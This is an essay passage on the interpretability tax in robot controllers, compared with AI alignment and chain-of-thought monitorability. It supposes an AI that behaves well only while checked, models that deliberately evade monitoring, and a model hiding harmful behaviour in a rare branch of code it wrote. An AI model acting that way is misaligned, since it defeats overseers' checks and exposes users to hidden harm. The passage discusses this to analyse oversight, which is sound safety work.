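Coding agents could reduce both the extra development work and the performance loss that come with readable programs. Interplas Insights reports that AI code generation makes robots quicker to set up and lets people without programming skills instruct them in ordinary language. The IFR also expects easier programming to lower the cost of deployment. In the experiments with frozen code, a language model needed little more than an hour per task to remove most of its controller's failures.

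In the adoption example, suppose a coding agent reduces the program's loss from 5 points to 3. With strong rivals, the company then loses 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 million euros, less than the 3 million it saves, so it keeps the program even without a rule. This is Christiano's second option, reducing the tax instead of finding ways to pay it.

However, coding agents can also help people who train networks by writing reward functions, building simulators and analysing failures. If they made a network so much cheaper to debug and certify that the program saved only 2 million, the company would drop the program again.

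Code written by agents may also grow too long to read, as the frozen tools for the RoboDojo benchmark did. Adding lines takes almost no extra work when an agent writes them, and a company that competes on success rates has no reason to keep a program short unless its customers or an examiner insist. Competition could therefore make robot controllers unreadable even if companies never replace the programs with networks.

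### How far the comparison with advanced AI goes

There is a reasonable case that robotics is a warning for AI development. Several makers of legged robots adopted neural networks once these controlled walking better than engineered controllers did, even though networks are hard to inspect. If companies accept that difficulty when a falling machine can injure someone, AI developers might also accept it when the risks are less tangible.

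Language models are a close parallel. Many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can read it for signs of trouble. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that changes in training or model design could end this opportunity. They propose that developers track whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored high on both measures.

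As with robots, it isn't clear that the readable version performs worse. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and variable relationship between a model's ability and how well people can monitor its reasoning. For one small model, the two rose together in programming but moved in opposite directions in mathematics. Another model became highly monitorable after training on following instructions but performed much worse.

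Unlike a chain of thought, a frozen robot script is the controller, so only the script and the networks it calls determine what the robot does. A chain of thought can leave out what determined the answer, so Emmons and colleagues say that their measure can't replace tests with models that deliberately evade monitoring.

#### Failures that buyers can see

People who consider robotics a poor analogy can point out that robot failures are easy to notice. When a packing robot drops a box, its owner notices, loses money and complains to the supplier. If it injures someone, there is an accident report and usually an insurance claim. Buyers can learn from experience which robots are reliable and pay more for them, so the market rewards some kinds of safety.

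An advanced AI system that pursued a goal its developers didn't intend might behave well while anyone was checking. Buyers would then have no bad experience to learn from, and the damage might eventually exceed what any insurer could pay. The argument from competition is therefore stronger for such systems than for robots. If robot companies kept readable controllers, that would be weak evidence that AI developers will keep costly safety measures. If robot companies abandoned readable controllers, that would also be weak evidence that AI developers will abandon their safety measures, because a robot with an unreadable controller can still have a certified monitor that stops it.

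Some robot failures are hard to see. Gearbox wear may take months to show, and a single customer won't encounter a hazard that occurs once in a million hours. Robot makers have the same incentive to neglect these hazards as AI developers have to neglect hidden hazards in their systems, which is a reason for regulation.

#### Readable but not aligned

Readability and alignment are also different properties. In a comment on Paul Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Rohin Shah points out that Christiano separates alignment from competence and applies the tax only to alignment. A robot that drops a plate because it misjudged the friction is incompetent, not misaligned. Most failures in the robot benchmarks are of this kind, and a readable controller helps people find the mistake without changing the controller's purpose.

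A person can also write a readable program for a harmful purpose, and an unreadable network may do what its owner wants. The interpretability tax is an alignment tax only to the extent that people need to read the controller to find out whether it does what they want. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a 2026 position paper, argues more generally that researchers use "alignment" for several different ideals, and that a measure that promotes one can work against another.

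#### Unreadable authors

Finally, an unreadable model may have written the readable program. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models return summaries instead of their full reasoning, and that some of Anthropic's models omit the reasoning by default. An engineer who receives a script from such a model can read what the script does but may not learn why it contains a particular number.

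An engineer can check every case of a three-line rule, but this is harder with a script of several hundred lines. A constant that looks like an ordinary tuning value may come from a misunderstanding of the task, or work only in the scenes the model practised on. If a future model deliberately hid harmful behaviour, a branch that runs only in rare circumstances would be an obvious place for it.

An engineer can still learn things from the script that the model's explanation of its reasoning can't provide, because the robot executes the script. If they don't trust the model, they can test the script, use a solver to prove limits on its behavior, or delete parts with no clear purpose. These checks and edits get harder as the script gets longer, so the readability budget matters more when a model writes the script.
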